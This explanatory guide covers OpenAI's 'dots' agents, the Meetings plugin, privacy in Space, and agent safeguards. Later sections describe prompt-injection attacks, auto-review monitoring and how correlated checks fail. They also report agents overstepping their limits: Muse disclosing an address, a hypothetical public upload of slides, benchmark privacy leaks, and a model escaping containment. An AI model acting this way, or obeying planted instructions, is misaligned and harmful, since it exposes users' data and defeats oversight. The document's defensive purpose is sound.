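Workspace agents, the older team agents from April, look much like specialist dots. tokenfeed's *openai teaches teams to build bots that work while humans sleep* mentions one that searches the web for product feedback and files a report, and another that drafts sales emails in Gmail. A specialist dot has a responsibility instead of a set workflow, so it should have more room to decide how to do the work. The difference may be small for a routine job like a weekly report.

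| Helper | Whom it serves | Whose credentials it uses | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a shared page | The person who makes the request | That person's own ChatGPT account | That person, one request at a time |
| Personal dot | Its owner | Its owner's connected apps | Its owner, within the administrator's limits |
| Specialist dot | The organisation | Its own | The organisation, which defines its responsibility |
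| Workspace agent | A team | The connections in its setup; check whether they belong to the agent, its builder or each user | Its builder sets the workflow; team members make requests |

The best way to choose between them is usually by which credentials the job needs. If it needs Nadia's private email, Nadia's dot should do it. If it needs the company's order system and has to run while Nadia is on holiday, a specialist dot or a workspace agent makes more sense. ChatGPT is enough for rewriting a paragraph on the page.

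### When several people's dots meet

The four members of the bicycle light team could each have a dot, and all four dots could work on the launch page. Each dot works towards its owner's goals, so Nadia's and Claire's dots should each follow their own owner's instructions, even when both are working on the same paragraph.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether different people's dots can coordinate. Its help index has two articles devoted to dots, one about setup and one about privacy, security and safety, but none about coordination. The section headings of the launch announcement don't mention it either. A team shouldn't assume that Nadia's dot will check with Claire's before changing a figure, or that the two can divide up a job.

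Dots can still affect each other through the page. Suppose Claire has told her dot to keep the total budget at $58,000, and Omar has told his to keep the launch event's cost in line with the latest quote. The venue raises its price from $8,000 to $9,500. Omar's dot updates the event's cost, which brings the total to $59,500. Claire's dot then cuts $1,500 from advertising to get back to $58,000. Both dots have followed their instructions, but the company will spend less on advertising without anyone having decided that it should.

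The simplest protection is to let only one dot edit each part of the page and have the others comment. Claire's dot could have written "the event is now $1,500 over budget", and Claire and Omar could have settled the matter.

It is also unclear what happens if Omar tags Nadia's dot in a comment. He might only want it to correct a date, but he would be giving instructions to an agent that may have access to Nadia's email. Until OpenAI explains how a dot treats requests from coworkers, it would be safer for Omar to ask Nadia directly.

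People working alone may soon face this question too. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at launch that OpenAI plans to let users control several dots. Two dots with the same owner could still make conflicting budget choices if one is assigned to save money and the other to find the best venue.

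## How does the meeting plugin produce notes and summaries?

OpenAI's Meetings plugin turns spoken conversations into written notes and keeps them in Space. Mara's dot had no record of the discount she had promised a client on the phone. If she had taken that call on her Mac with the plugin running, her dot might have found the discount in the notes before it drafted the invoice.

### Which meetings it covers

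MeetGeek's *ChatGPT Meeting Notes*, a guide updated on 26 November 2026, describes the plugin in some detail. MeetGeek sells a competing note-taker, so it has a reason to emphasize the plugin's limits, but the guide's description of OpenAI's older recording feature closely matches OpenAI's help page.

The plugin is in beta and runs in the new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac. Only Pro and Business users can get it, and a Business workspace needs both Space and Meetings switched on. Plus subscribers have Space but not the plugin.

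The Meetings plugin takes notes on online calls and in-person conversations by listening through the user's Mac. The microphone picks up the user and anyone nearby, and the system audio (the sound the Mac is playing) supplies the voices on the other end of a call. The plugin can therefore take notes on a Zoom or Microsoft Teams call without joining it, whereas many note-taking products send in a bot that appears in the list of participants.

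The app can detect when a call starts or remind the user of a calendar meeting, but the user still has to click "Take notes". Detecting calls is useful because many aren't on a calendar. MeetGeek cites Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, which found that more than half of meetings in Microsoft 365 were ad hoc calls. A session can last up to four hours.

### From speech to a page of notes

OpenAI's software first converts the meeting's audio into a written transcript. A language model then reads the transcript and picks out what seems important.

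OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, the help page for the older feature, explains the steps more fully, and the plugin probably works in much the same way. The user gives the app access to the microphone and system audio. ChatGPT transcribes the conversation live, and the user can pause and resume. When the user stops recording and clicks "Send", ChatGPT uploads the transcript and writes the notes. It tries to tell the speakers apart and gives anyone it can't identify a label such as "Speaker 1", which the user can correct afterwards.

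The plugin produces a private page for each meeting, with a personalised summary and suggested action items (tasks to do after the meeting). "Personalised" presumably means that the summary focuses on what matters to the person who took the notes. If so, Nadia and Claire could both run the plugin in the same meeting and get different summaries. A team that wants one agreed record can choose one person to take the notes.

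Nadia can share her page with the others, but they will see only the notes, not the transcript. This keeps stray remarks from being passed around the company. It also means only Nadia can check the notes against what people said.

### What ChatGPT and dots can do with the notes

The plugin's listing in ChatGPT includes suggested questions about what people decided and committed to. Because the notes are in Space, the user should also be able to ask ChatGPT to turn them into, for example, a follow-up email or a task list.

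OpenAI clearly wants dots to use meeting notes too. It advertised a DevDay session about a 2 a.m. computer outage, in which meeting notes help a "persistent personal agent" investigate the problem and keep the team informed. For instance, the agent could learn from an earlier meeting's notes that someone had planned to change a server that evening.

After each weekly call, Nadia on the bicycle light team could ask her dot to compare the notes with the launch page and list anything that no longer matches.

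Users can add past meetings to the plugin's archive. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* refers to historical meetings imported into Meetings but doesn't explain how to import them.

### How it differs from Record

ChatGPT could take meeting notes before the plugin existed. OpenAI launched Record, also known as record mode, in June 2025 for its business and university customers. ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings and connect to tools* described it as a competitor to Otter.AI and Zoom's transcription tools. Like the plugin, Record listened through the Mac instead of sending a bot, which 9to5Mac called a key difference from Notion's and Zoom's meeting tools.

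*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Record to record, transcribe, and summarize audio* (Voggt, 2025) reported a limit of 120 minutes per session. Plus subscribers got Record a month later with the same limit, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Gets Record Mode on Mac for Meeting Transcription* (2025). OpenAI has since doubled the limit to four hours. Its help index for November 2026 still lists Record and the Meetings plugin separately.

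| | Record | Meetings plugin |
|---|---|---|
| App | ChatGPT app for macOS | New ChatGPT desktop app for Mac |
| Plans | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | Pro and Business |
| How it starts | The user clicks "Record"; it can also join Google Meet calls from the calendar | The user clicks "Take notes", sometimes after a prompt from the app |
| Longest session | Four hours | Four hours |
| Notes | In a canvas in the chat, or attached to the recording | On a private page in Space |
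| Later use | New chats can draw on past recordings if the user allows it | The notes stay in Space |

The plugin's biggest change from Record is that it puts the notes on a page the user can share. Record usually puts them in its user's chat history, where ChatGPT can use them if the "Reference record history" setting is on. The user can then ask what the team decided on Monday, but coworkers can't open the notes and correct them.

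The two products also overlap confusingly. OpenAI tells people who can't find a recording's notes to look under "Record or Meetings", so the company may be gradually merging the products.

People without a suitable Mac or plan can still download a transcript from Zoom, Teams or Google Meet and paste it into ChatGPT, even on the free plan. Uploading a recording is less practical because, according to MeetGeek, an ordinary chat on a paid plan accepts clips of up to six minutes, which is too short for most meetings.

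### How often are the notes wrong?

OpenAI's help page for Record advises users to check important information. Neither that page nor MeetGeek's description of the plugin gives an error rate, so readers can't tell from them whether one in 10 summaries misreports a decision or one in 1,000.

Both the transcript and the summary can contain errors. A transcription error changes what someone said, for example by turning "fifteen" into "fifty". A labelling error attributes the words to the wrong person, so Omar may get a task that Ben accepted. Labelling errors seem most likely when several people share one microphone. Even if the transcript is perfect, the summary can omit a decision or include one that nobody made.

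OpenAI recommends using a headset and reducing background noise to get better transcripts, and says that Record works best in English. So Jonas, the freelancer in Berlin, should check notes from a German call more carefully than Mara checks notes from an English one.

Record deletes the audio as soon as it has made the transcript, so nobody can replay it to check for a transcription error, such as "fifty" where a supplier said "fifteen". The plugin may well delete its audio too, so it makes sense to confirm important numbers in writing.

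On omissions, MeetGeek cites *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study which found that language models sometimes missed information in the middle of long inputs. A decision made halfway through a three-hour meeting would be in that position. But *Lost in the Middle* tested older models than those now in ChatGPT and didn't test meeting notes. Its findings are a good reason to check the notes from long meetings, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how often the plugin fails.

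A team can roughly estimate how accurate the notes are for its own meetings. Two people write down every decision and task from five meetings before they look at the notes, then count how many items are missing from the notes, made up or assigned to the wrong person.

Even a perfect score in such a small test wouldn't prove much. If a team checks *n* decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming errors are independent). With 30 decisions, that is about 10%. The team would have to check about 300 without finding an error to put the rate below 1%.

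### How a "maybe" becomes a decision

In a call about the bicycle light, which the company plans to sell for $45, Omar says, "We could maybe go down to $39 if the shops push back, but I'd want to see Claire's numbers first." Claire promises to check the profit margin by Friday. Ben replies, "OK, I'm seeing the shops on Thursday," and they move on.

Nadia's notes list a decision to cut the price to $39 and a task for Ben to tell the shops on Thursday. Anyone who had missed the call would believe both. But Nadia doesn't remember agreeing to a new price, so she searches the transcript for "39" and reads the lines around it.

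| In the notes | In the transcript | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: cut the price to $39 | Omar says "could maybe" and attaches two conditions; nobody agrees to the cut | Open question: should the price fall to $39? |
| Ben will tell the shops on Thursday | Ben says only that he is seeing them | Ben meets the shops; the price is still $45 |
| Nothing about Claire | Claire promises to check the margin by Friday | Claire will check the margin at $39 by Friday |

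The most misleading word in the transcript is Ben's "OK". He is only acknowledging what the others have said, but it looks like agreement because it comes straight after a proposal about the price. To avoid this mistake, Nadia has to look for a person who accepts the proposal and has the authority to do so. She should also look for conditions, which are easy to lose when a summary shortens a long sentence.

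If Nadia had shared the notes without checking them, Ben could have offered the shops the $39 price a day before Claire finished her calculation. On an order of 1,000 lights, that would have cost the company $6,000. The mistake could have spread faster if Ben had told his dot to keep the price list in line with the latest decisions, because the dot might have changed the price before anyone reread the notes.

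MeetGeek addresses this problem with a prompt that tells ChatGPT to list a proposal as a decision only if someone confirms that the group agreed to it, and to write "not mentioned" when a task has no owner or deadline. Nadia could paste the transcript into a chat with that prompt and compare the result with the plugin's notes. The prompt can't correct errors in the transcript, though. If the software had missed the word "maybe", the transcript would have contained less evidence that Omar was unsure.

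The team can also help the plugin write accurate notes by ending each call with a spoken recap. If Nadia says, "We haven't decided on the price, and Claire will report on Friday," the transcript will contain a clear statement of both points, and anyone who disagrees can say so right away.

### Asking for permission

Everyone in a meeting can see a meeting bot, but the Meetings plugin gives the other participants no visible sign of its presence. It reminds the user to ask for everyone's permission, but only the user sees the reminder, so the others will know about the notes only if the user tells them. OpenAI makes users of Record responsible for getting the right consents and following the law wherever they and the people they record are located.

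Those laws differ mainly in whose consent they require. Under US federal law and in most states, including New York, a participant may record a conversation without telling the others, because the participant's own consent is enough. Other states, including California and Illinois, generally require everyone's consent for a private conversation. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech can be a crime.

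One-party rules mostly target outsiders who listen in. A participant has already heard the conversation and could repeat it to anyone, so a recording seems to add little harm. All-party rules treat the recording itself as a harm, because people speak more freely when they expect no record to be kept, and an exact copy can hurt them in ways a recollection can't.

A call between places with different consent rules may have to satisfy the stricter one. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California. Someone in New York who takes notes on a call with Mara in Chicago and Jonas in Berlin can't safely rely on New York's one-party rule.

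Deleting the audio afterwards probably doesn't solve the problem, since these laws generally apply to recording itself. Users who aren't sure whether the plugin counts as a recorder in a particular country should assume it does.

The simplest policy is to ask everyone every time, before clicking "Take notes". Nadia might say: "I'd like ChatGPT to take notes. It will listen to the call and make a transcript that I can read. Is that all right with everyone?" She should mention the transcript because people who agree to "notes" may expect only a few bullet points. She should ask again when someone joins late, and take notes by hand if anyone says no.

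## Who can see what in Space, and what can a dot reveal?

When someone shares a page in Space, its readers can see the page but not the chats, memories and source files behind it. The main risk is that ChatGPT or a dot will include information on the page that some of its readers aren't allowed to see, because both can read things those readers can't.

### Who can open a shared page

Opening someone else's page or slide deck requires permission and an account that includes Space. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布向ChatGPT Plus用户开放Spaces协作空间，支持多人共同编辑* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, adds that Space had no public links as of 21 November. OpenAI could change this, since it already has a way to publish Sites publicly. For now, forwarding a page's address to a stranger reveals nothing, though someone with access can still copy the text into an email.

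A link to a chat from a personal account shows the chat as it was when the user shared it. In an organisation's workspace, only members can open the link, but it can also show messages the user adds later. If someone shares a chat about the launch plan on Monday and asks about a pay rise in the same chat on Tuesday, colleagues with the link may see that question too.

OpenAI describes its levels of access most clearly for Library, ChatGPT's file storage. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, since 9 September users have been able to invite specific people as Viewers or Editors, open a file to the whole workspace, and later change or remove that access. Space probably uses the same two levels. In Library, a file that Ben uploads to Nadia's shared folder belongs to Nadia. If she removes him from the folder, he loses access to the file, so he should keep a copy elsewhere.

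Enterprise users can also share a page or an entire space with a team instead of naming each reader. This saves time but makes it easier to forget who has access. A contractor who joins in March can presumably open everything coworkers shared with the team in January.

### What administrators can restrict

In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, administrators can stop members from creating new Library shares or changing who has access to existing ones. People keep access to anything coworkers have already shared with them, so turning sharing off doesn't fix a leak. Someone has to remove the readers from the leaked file.

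Organisations can also set different rules for different roles, so the finance department might have an app that the sales staff don't. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, only workspace owners can create and assign custom roles. Business administrators have a simpler control for managing which apps are available to the whole workspace.

A more precise option is to keep sensitive files away from ChatGPT. Many companies put sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", on documents and emails in Microsoft's software. OpenAI lets administrators exclude Outlook emails and SharePoint files that have particular labels, and restrict which shared drives ChatGPT can reach in Google Drive. If the salary file had an excluded label, ChatGPT couldn't retrieve it, even for a manager who is allowed to open it. Dots use connected apps too, so the exclusion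 should cover them, but an administrator should test that with a harmless file first. The exclusion also depends on people applying labels, so it won't catch an unlabelled email that someone has pasted the salaries into.

### What stays private

Adding someone to a team doesn't share anyone's personal chats or app connections. It also doesn't override the organisation's access controls, so if a page links to a Google Drive file, readers without permission in Drive shouldn't be able to open it.

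An uploaded file is different because it is a copy. In the bicycle light launch, Nadia uploaded Claire's budget to a space and shared the space with Omar and Ben. If Claire later removes Ben from the original on the company's drive, he can still open the copy. If Nadia had linked to the original instead, Claire would have kept control over who could open it, although ChatGPT could still have copied its figures onto the page.

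### How private details reach the page

Kárník (2026), in *ChatGPT Space dostanou i předplatitelé Plus*, warns that when memory is on, details from a user's earlier conversations can end up on a shared page. Someone who shares a plan that ChatGPT wrote using its memory may not know what is in it, whereas they would if they had written it themselves.

A dot starts with context from its owner's ChatGPT memory. OpenAI says this memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region.

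Suppose Claire asks ChatGPT in a private chat how to tell staff that the company may cut a sales job. Two weeks later she asks it for a page of possible savings for next year and shares the page with Ben's sales team. The ninth item is "one sales position". ChatGPT has answered her request well and every permission has worked as intended, but the sales team has learned from the page that a sales job may be cut.

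Claire could turn memory off before asking for a page that other people will read. But her email would stay connected, so ChatGPT might find the same fact there. She would still need to check the whole page for anything she hadn't expected to see.

Reading a page once before sharing it may not be enough if the page changes later. 凤凰网 writes that users can link a page to connected tools so that its contents update automatically, which sounds like the "Keep updated" feature that OpenAI had not released at launch. Anyone who shares such a page also shares whatever information later updates add to it.

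Information can leave the workspace too. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, if permitted, relevant memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The app's maker then handles them under its own privacy policy. ChatGPT can also use details from a conversation in a web search, although some connected sources restrict this.

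### How an average reveals a salary

A summary can disclose a number that doesn't appear in it. Suppose Ben manages three salespeople, Ines, Paul and Yusuf. He can open the company's salary file, but they can't. He asks his dot to prepare a page about next year's sales budget and shares the page with them. The dot reads the salary file and writes, "The average salary in the team is $62,000."

| Person | Salary | What Ines knows |
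|---|---|---|
| Ines | $58,000 | Her own salary |
| Paul | $61,000 | Paul told her |
| Yusuf | $67,000 | Nothing, until she reads the page |

Three salaries with an average of $62,000 add up to $186,000. Ines subtracts the two she knows:

$186,000 − $58,000 − $61,000 = $67,000

She now knows Yusuf's exact salary, although she has never opened the file and the dot never wrote the figure down. Even if Paul had said nothing, she would have known that the other two earn $128,000 between them, an average of $64,000, so at least one of them earns at least $6,000 more than she does.

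Rounding the average would still reveal roughly what Yusuf earns. If the dot had rounded it to the nearest thousand, the true total could be anywhere from $184,500 to $187,500, which puts Yusuf's salary between $65,500 and $68,500.

A larger team makes this calculation much harder, because Ines would need to know everyone's salary except one. But if a dot keeps the page current, anyone who sees the average before and after a new person joins can work out that person's salary without already knowing anyone's. Suppose Kim joins the team and the average rises to $63,500. Four salaries now add up to $254,000, which is $68,000 more than before, so Kim earns $68,000.

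The same subtraction works when a team grows from 30 people to 31. If the dot gives both averages to the nearest dollar, the result will be within about $31 of the newcomer's salary. If it rounds them to the nearest thousand, the result could be off by more than $30,000, which is too inaccurate to reveal the salary. Rounding therefore protects large groups much better than small ones.

Ben's best option is to leave the average out. The team needs to know how much it can spend on travel and samples, and the page can give that amount without mentioning salaries. If he and Claire need the average, the dot can put it on a page that only they can open.

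### Reading for one person, writing for many

The salary page is an example of a general problem. Ben's dot reads with Ben's permissions but writes for people who don't have them. A file's permissions control who can open it, but they don't protect a fact from the file once a person or a dot has written that fact elsewhere.

A strict rule would prevent this by letting people read a dot's page only if they are allowed to read every file the dot has read. The page then couldn't give anyone forbidden information from those files. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who were working on security for US military computers, described a version of this rule in which a program with access to secret data can't write to a less secret file. This restriction is usually called "no write down".

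But the rule would also block most useful work. Suppose Nadia, Claire and Ben may read the bicycle light budget, while only Nadia and Omar belong to the supplier's Slack channel. Under the strict rule, only Nadia, who is in both groups, could read a page that draws on both sources, even if it used only the delivery date and the total. Somebody has to decide which facts are harmless enough to pass on, and in Space that is often ChatGPT or a dot.

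Ben could also have revealed the average by typing it himself, but he would have opened the salary file for a reason and would probably have remembered that it was restricted. A dot may read dozens of files for one page, some of them during research that nobody requested, and its owner may not know which ones it used. Information can leak this way without an attacker, but someone who can manipulate a dot could also deliberately make it reveal information.

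OpenAI has avoided the problem in Sites that use each visitor's own connected apps. In Enterprise workspaces, the visitor approves read-only access, and background tasks can't reuse it after the visit. Because the data comes from their own apps, Ben and Omar may see different issues on the same dashboard. Doing this on a page would defeat its purpose, which is to give everyone the same text.

In Enterprise workspaces, a team owner can enable an app connection for the whole team, and the connected account's permissions determine what a team task can read. If that account can open a salary folder, the task can too, even if nobody on the team can. The safest account for a shared task is one that can open only what the whole team may see.

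Ben has only one personal dot, so he can't keep one for salaries and another for shared pages. He could keep the salary app disconnected, or use ChatGPT for the shared page and attach the files himself. A company that needs such pages regularly could use a specialist dot with no access to salaries.

### How often do AI agents tell the wrong people?

Researchers who study this often use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. It holds that whether sharing a fact is acceptable depends on who receives it, whom it concerns and why it is shared. For example, Ben may properly send a salary figure to the payroll department but not to Ines. An agent that shared nothing would be useless, so a good test also has to check whether the agent shares what the task needs.

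*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested whether models reveal remembered personal details only when a task calls for them. It gave models a series of tasks for invented users, each with more than 100 personal details. Each detail was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld, and models that leaked fewer details often did so by leaving out ones the task required.

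GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a violation rate of 0.1% on a single task. Over 40 tasks the rate rose to 9.6%, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. This matters more for a dot than for a chatbot because a dot works for months with the same memory, and a leak that is rare in any one task can become likely over hundreds. If each task had an independent 0.25% chance of revealing a particular detail, the chance of revealing it at least once in 40 tasks would be about 9.5%.

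Telling the models to be careful didn't solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing instead of judging each detail. So "protect confidential information" is probably too vague an instruction for Ben's dot, while "never use the salary file for a page that my team can read" leaves it less to judge.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks that required them to work together. Each agent had private information that mattered to the outcome, as in a negotiation, and none was trying to attack another. Despite explicit instructions to keep the information private, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. The tasks were deliberately hard because agents couldn't just ignore their private information, so leak rates are likely to be lower in routine office work. But the results are a reason for caution if Nadia's dot and Claire's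 dot negotiate over a budget.

*PrivacyLens*, an older benchmark (Shao and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why asking an agent about privacy is a poor test of how it will behave. Models often answered correctly when asked whether sharing a detail would be acceptable, then shared it anyway while carrying out a task. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

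All three studies used invented people and tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which dots ran on at launch. Newer models may do much better, so the percentages aren't estimates for dots. The finding that small risks add up is more likely to apply to dots, because it follows from doing many tasks with the same private information.

A company can run its own version of these tests. It could put an invented salary file and an invented complaint about a coworker among a test account's files, ask for 50 ordinary shared pages, and search those pages for details from either one. It should also check whether each page contains what its readers needed.

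### Training and administrators' access

Pages, chats and app data also pass through OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces by default. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets OpenAI train on eligible conversation content, with extra restrictions for some connected apps. It has long been on by default, so subscribers who object need to turn it off.

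Mara and Jonas, who share pages from personal accounts, should both do so. If Jonas pastes part of Mara's page into a chat, his setting, not Mara's, probably applies to that chat.

According to OpenAI, coworkers on the Business plan don't automatically see each other's chats, and their administrator doesn't gain access to ordinary private conversations just by holding that role. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, however, authorised administrators can get conversation records through the Compliance Platform if the organisation has set it up. Employees can lock a chat behind a four-digit PIN, which protects it from someone who picks up their unlocked phone, but locked chats still appear in the records available to the employer.

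The same system can record ChatGPT's requests to an app, some of what the app returned, and when users connected or disconnected the app. In Ben's case, the record might show a request for the salary file shortly before the average appeared on the page, but an investigator would have to connect the two events.

### Deleting what a dot has learned

Disconnecting an app stops future access through that connection, but it doesn't delete the chats, saved files or memories that ChatGPT has already made from the app's data. If Ben wants to remove the salaries, he has to correct the page, disconnect the app, and check his chats and memory separately. He can't take back what his team has already read or exported.

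OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says qualifying organisations can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. For the older workspace agents in Slack, the app's listing gives a minimum retention period of 90 days and says OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025, for example, a US court made OpenAI preserve deleted chats from many users for several months during a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

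Personal users can export and delete their ChatGPT conversations and data. It is less clear what they can export and delete from a dot, which also does research without being asked and keeps what it learns about its owner. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot and controls for its owner's information. But OpenAI's general rules for connected apps don't mention dots and refer mainly to conversations. A dot may read 40 emails during background research and mention only one, and its notes may never appear in a chat.

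| Subject | Documented rule | What to establish before connecting sensitive files |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive research | The dot's tools for it are read-only | Whether OpenAI keeps, or on personal plans trains on, material that the dot read but didn't use |
| A dot's notes to itself | The dot starts with ChatGPT memory and learns from feedback | Whether the owner can read and delete every note, and whether clearing ChatGPT's memory also clears the dot's |
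| Lost access to a file | Connected apps follow the permissions of the connected account | Whether the dot can still use what it learned from the file earlier |
| Audit records | Enterprise and Edu records can include requests to apps and related responses | Whether they cover background research and identify the source of a sentence on a page |

An owner can test the third point safely. Ben could let his dot read a file containing an invented code word, remove the file from the connected account, and ask for the code word a day later. If the dot still gives the code word, disconnecting the salary file won't erase the salaries from its memory either.

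## What keeps a dot from acting wrongly or being manipulated?

A dot can send emails, edit files and sign in to websites while its owner is asleep. OpenAI limits what a dot can reach, checks its actions before the dot carries them out, and leaves the riskiest ones to the owner. How much each safeguard helps depends on what has gone wrong.

### Misunderstanding, overreach and manipulation

Ben, who runs sales for the bicycle light, tells his dot, "Send Harbour Cycles the final slides." Harbour Cycles is a shop that may stock the light, and the slides are in Space.

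The dot could try to do what Ben wants but misunderstand him. The team has two finished decks, one for shops and one for its own sales staff, and the dot might send the staff deck, which includes the profit margin.

A dot could also overreach by pursuing the right goal in a way its owner would reject. If the shop's deck is too big to email, the dot might upload it to a public file-sharing site and send a link. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's rival agent, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them there. A buyer may need an address at some point, but the user would have wanted to decide when to share it.

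Someone else could also manipulate the dot. In a prompt injection, an AI system reads text containing instructions that its user never gave. In OpenAI's example, an agent has access to its user's email, and an attacker sends the user a message that tricks the agent into finding bank statements and sharing them with the attacker.

Clearer instructions prevent many misunderstandings, and Ben could have avoided this one by writing "the shop version". They help less with overreach, because he would have to think of every bad method in advance, and hardly at all with prompt injection. Unlike a misunderstanding, prompt injection is also deliberate, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

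### Limiting what a dot can reach

If a dot opens a harmful file or runs faulty code on its cloud computer, the files on its owner's laptop should be safe. But the separate computer doesn't protect connected apps, since a dot with access to Ben's email can send a bad email from any computer. Owners can also give a dot access to their own laptop, which removes much of the protection.

Proactive research has tighter limits. Its tools are read-only and can't control a browser, according to TechSpot. Strict limits make sense here because the dot may be reading dozens of emails and files with nobody watching. If one of them contains a planted instruction, the dot has no tool to carry it out at that moment.

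A dot could still remember what it read. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that a dot and ChatGPT share memories and that owners can't currently view, edit or delete a dot's individual memories. Suppose a malicious file leads Ben's dot to store a false memory that a supplier has a new bank account. Ben could tell the dot that this is false, but he couldn't look through its memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops the sharing but doesn't erase the memories the dot already has.

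Owners can limit the dot's browser too. With the "Always ask" setting, a dot asks permission before opening each new website. OpenAI advises against "Always allow". "Always ask" would probably have stopped Ben's dot from uploading to the file-sharing site, unless it had used that site before.

### Rules and a second check

With Custom Rules, an owner decides which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Ben could let his dot draft emails freely, require approval before it sends one outside the company, and block it from deleting files.

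Rules like these work well against overreach and manipulation because they apply to the action, whatever the reason for it. A dot that believes it has a good reason to email a stranger still has to ask. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published six months before dots, compares an AI agent with a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds, and the cap works even when the worker believes the lie.

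The weakness is that Ben has to foresee the problem. If his rules cover email but not uploads, the dot can make the deck public without asking him.

Auto-review covers some of what he forgets. Before a dot acts, a separate check compares the action with the user's instructions and safety requirements. It should catch a public copy of the slides, because Ben asked only for an email to one shop. It is less likely to catch the wrong deck, because "the final slides" is as ambiguous to the check as it was to the dot.

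Checking the dot's actions is probably also easier than checking everything it reads. OpenAI found that filters that try to separate malicious text from normal text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. Checking an action can involve a simpler question, such as whether anything in Ben's request explains why a stranger should get the file.

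### Passwords, payments and the off switch

Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to some websites with their owners' saved passwords. The owner picks the login in a password manager and approves its use. OpenAI says the AI model never sees the password if the owner uses 1Password or types the password into a special sign-in form in ChatGPT. That would stop an attacker from tricking the model into revealing it. These methods don't protect passwords that someone pastes into a chat or writes in a document, so a team should never keep passwords on a page in Space.

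Hiding the password doesn't limit what the dot can do after it signs in. Xcelcor points out that once the owner approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. If Ben approves a login to the supplier's ordering site on Monday, his dot may still be signed in when it reads a malicious file on Thursday. He can sign it out by clearing the site's cookies in the browser settings.

The owner must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. OpenAI also designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. Handing over is a stronger safeguard than asking, because Ben has to make the transfer himself instead of just tapping "approve". It also takes the most time, so it only makes sense for actions that are rare or would do serious harm if done wrong.

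The remaining safeguards work after a dot has started. OpenAI monitors dots for security problems and can pause a dot that seems to have one. This could stop an attack the owner hasn't noticed, although a fast attack may finish before the pause. Owners can also pause a dot from its profile menu, and can open a task in Activity View to see each step the dot took. Xcelcor recommends checking once a week, which is enough to find repeated mistakes but too late to stop an email sent days earlier.

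Testing a dot's pause button on a harmless task is sensible because stop controls can fail. TechSpot reported in September that a kill switch had failed when one of OpenAI's models escaped containment, though that happened in OpenAI's own training work and not with a dot.

### One email, from request to sending

Ben has a rule that every email to someone outside the company needs his approval. His request would go through roughly these steps, though OpenAI may run the checks in a different order:

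1. **The dot** searches Space for the final slides, chooses a deck and finds the shop's address in Ben's email.
2. **The dot** drafts the email and attaches the deck. Nothing has left the company yet.
3. **Custom Rules** identify this as an email to an outsider, so the dot can't send it alone.
4. **Auto-review** compares the recipient, the file and the message with what Ben asked for.
5. **Ben** gets a request for approval. He opens the attachment, checks the address and approves.
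6. **The dot** sends the email through Ben's connected account.
7. **Activity View** shows what the dot did, in case the shop says it received the wrong file.

The same checks do quite different things for the three failures:

| What goes wrong | Custom Rules | Auto-review | Ben's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dot attaches the staff deck | Hold the email for Ben | Probably misses it, because the deck is final and the recipient is right | Catches it if he opens the attachment |
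| The dot puts the deck on a public site | Do nothing, since his rule covers only email | Should catch it | Comes too late, because the deck is already public when the email reaches him |
| A planted instruction adds a stranger to the email | Hold the email for Ben | Should catch it, because Ben named one recipient | Catches it if he reads the addresses |

Ben thinks of the job as sending an email, but the dot takes several actions to do it, and the harmful one, the public upload, comes before the email. A rule that covers "sharing anything outside the company" would be better than one that covers only email.

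Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one if they fail independently. Say a planted instruction fools the dot once in 100 tries, auto-review misses one bad action in 10, and Ben misses one in five. These numbers are invented, but together they would let through only one attack in 5,000:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

If every text that fools the dot also fools auto-review, the second check adds nothing and the failure rate stays at one in 500. This could happen if both use similar models and read the same text. Auto-review's value therefore depends partly on what it sees. Showing it Ben's request and the proposed action, but not the suspicious file, would be safer.

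### Why shared files make manipulation easier

OpenAI says an attack needs a "source" and a "sink". The source is a way to get text in front of the agent, and the sink is an action that does harm in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. Space has many sources, because anyone who can edit a page can write text that every colleague's dot may later read. Those dots also have different sinks. Omar's may be able to post on the company's social media, while Claire's can read its financial accounts.

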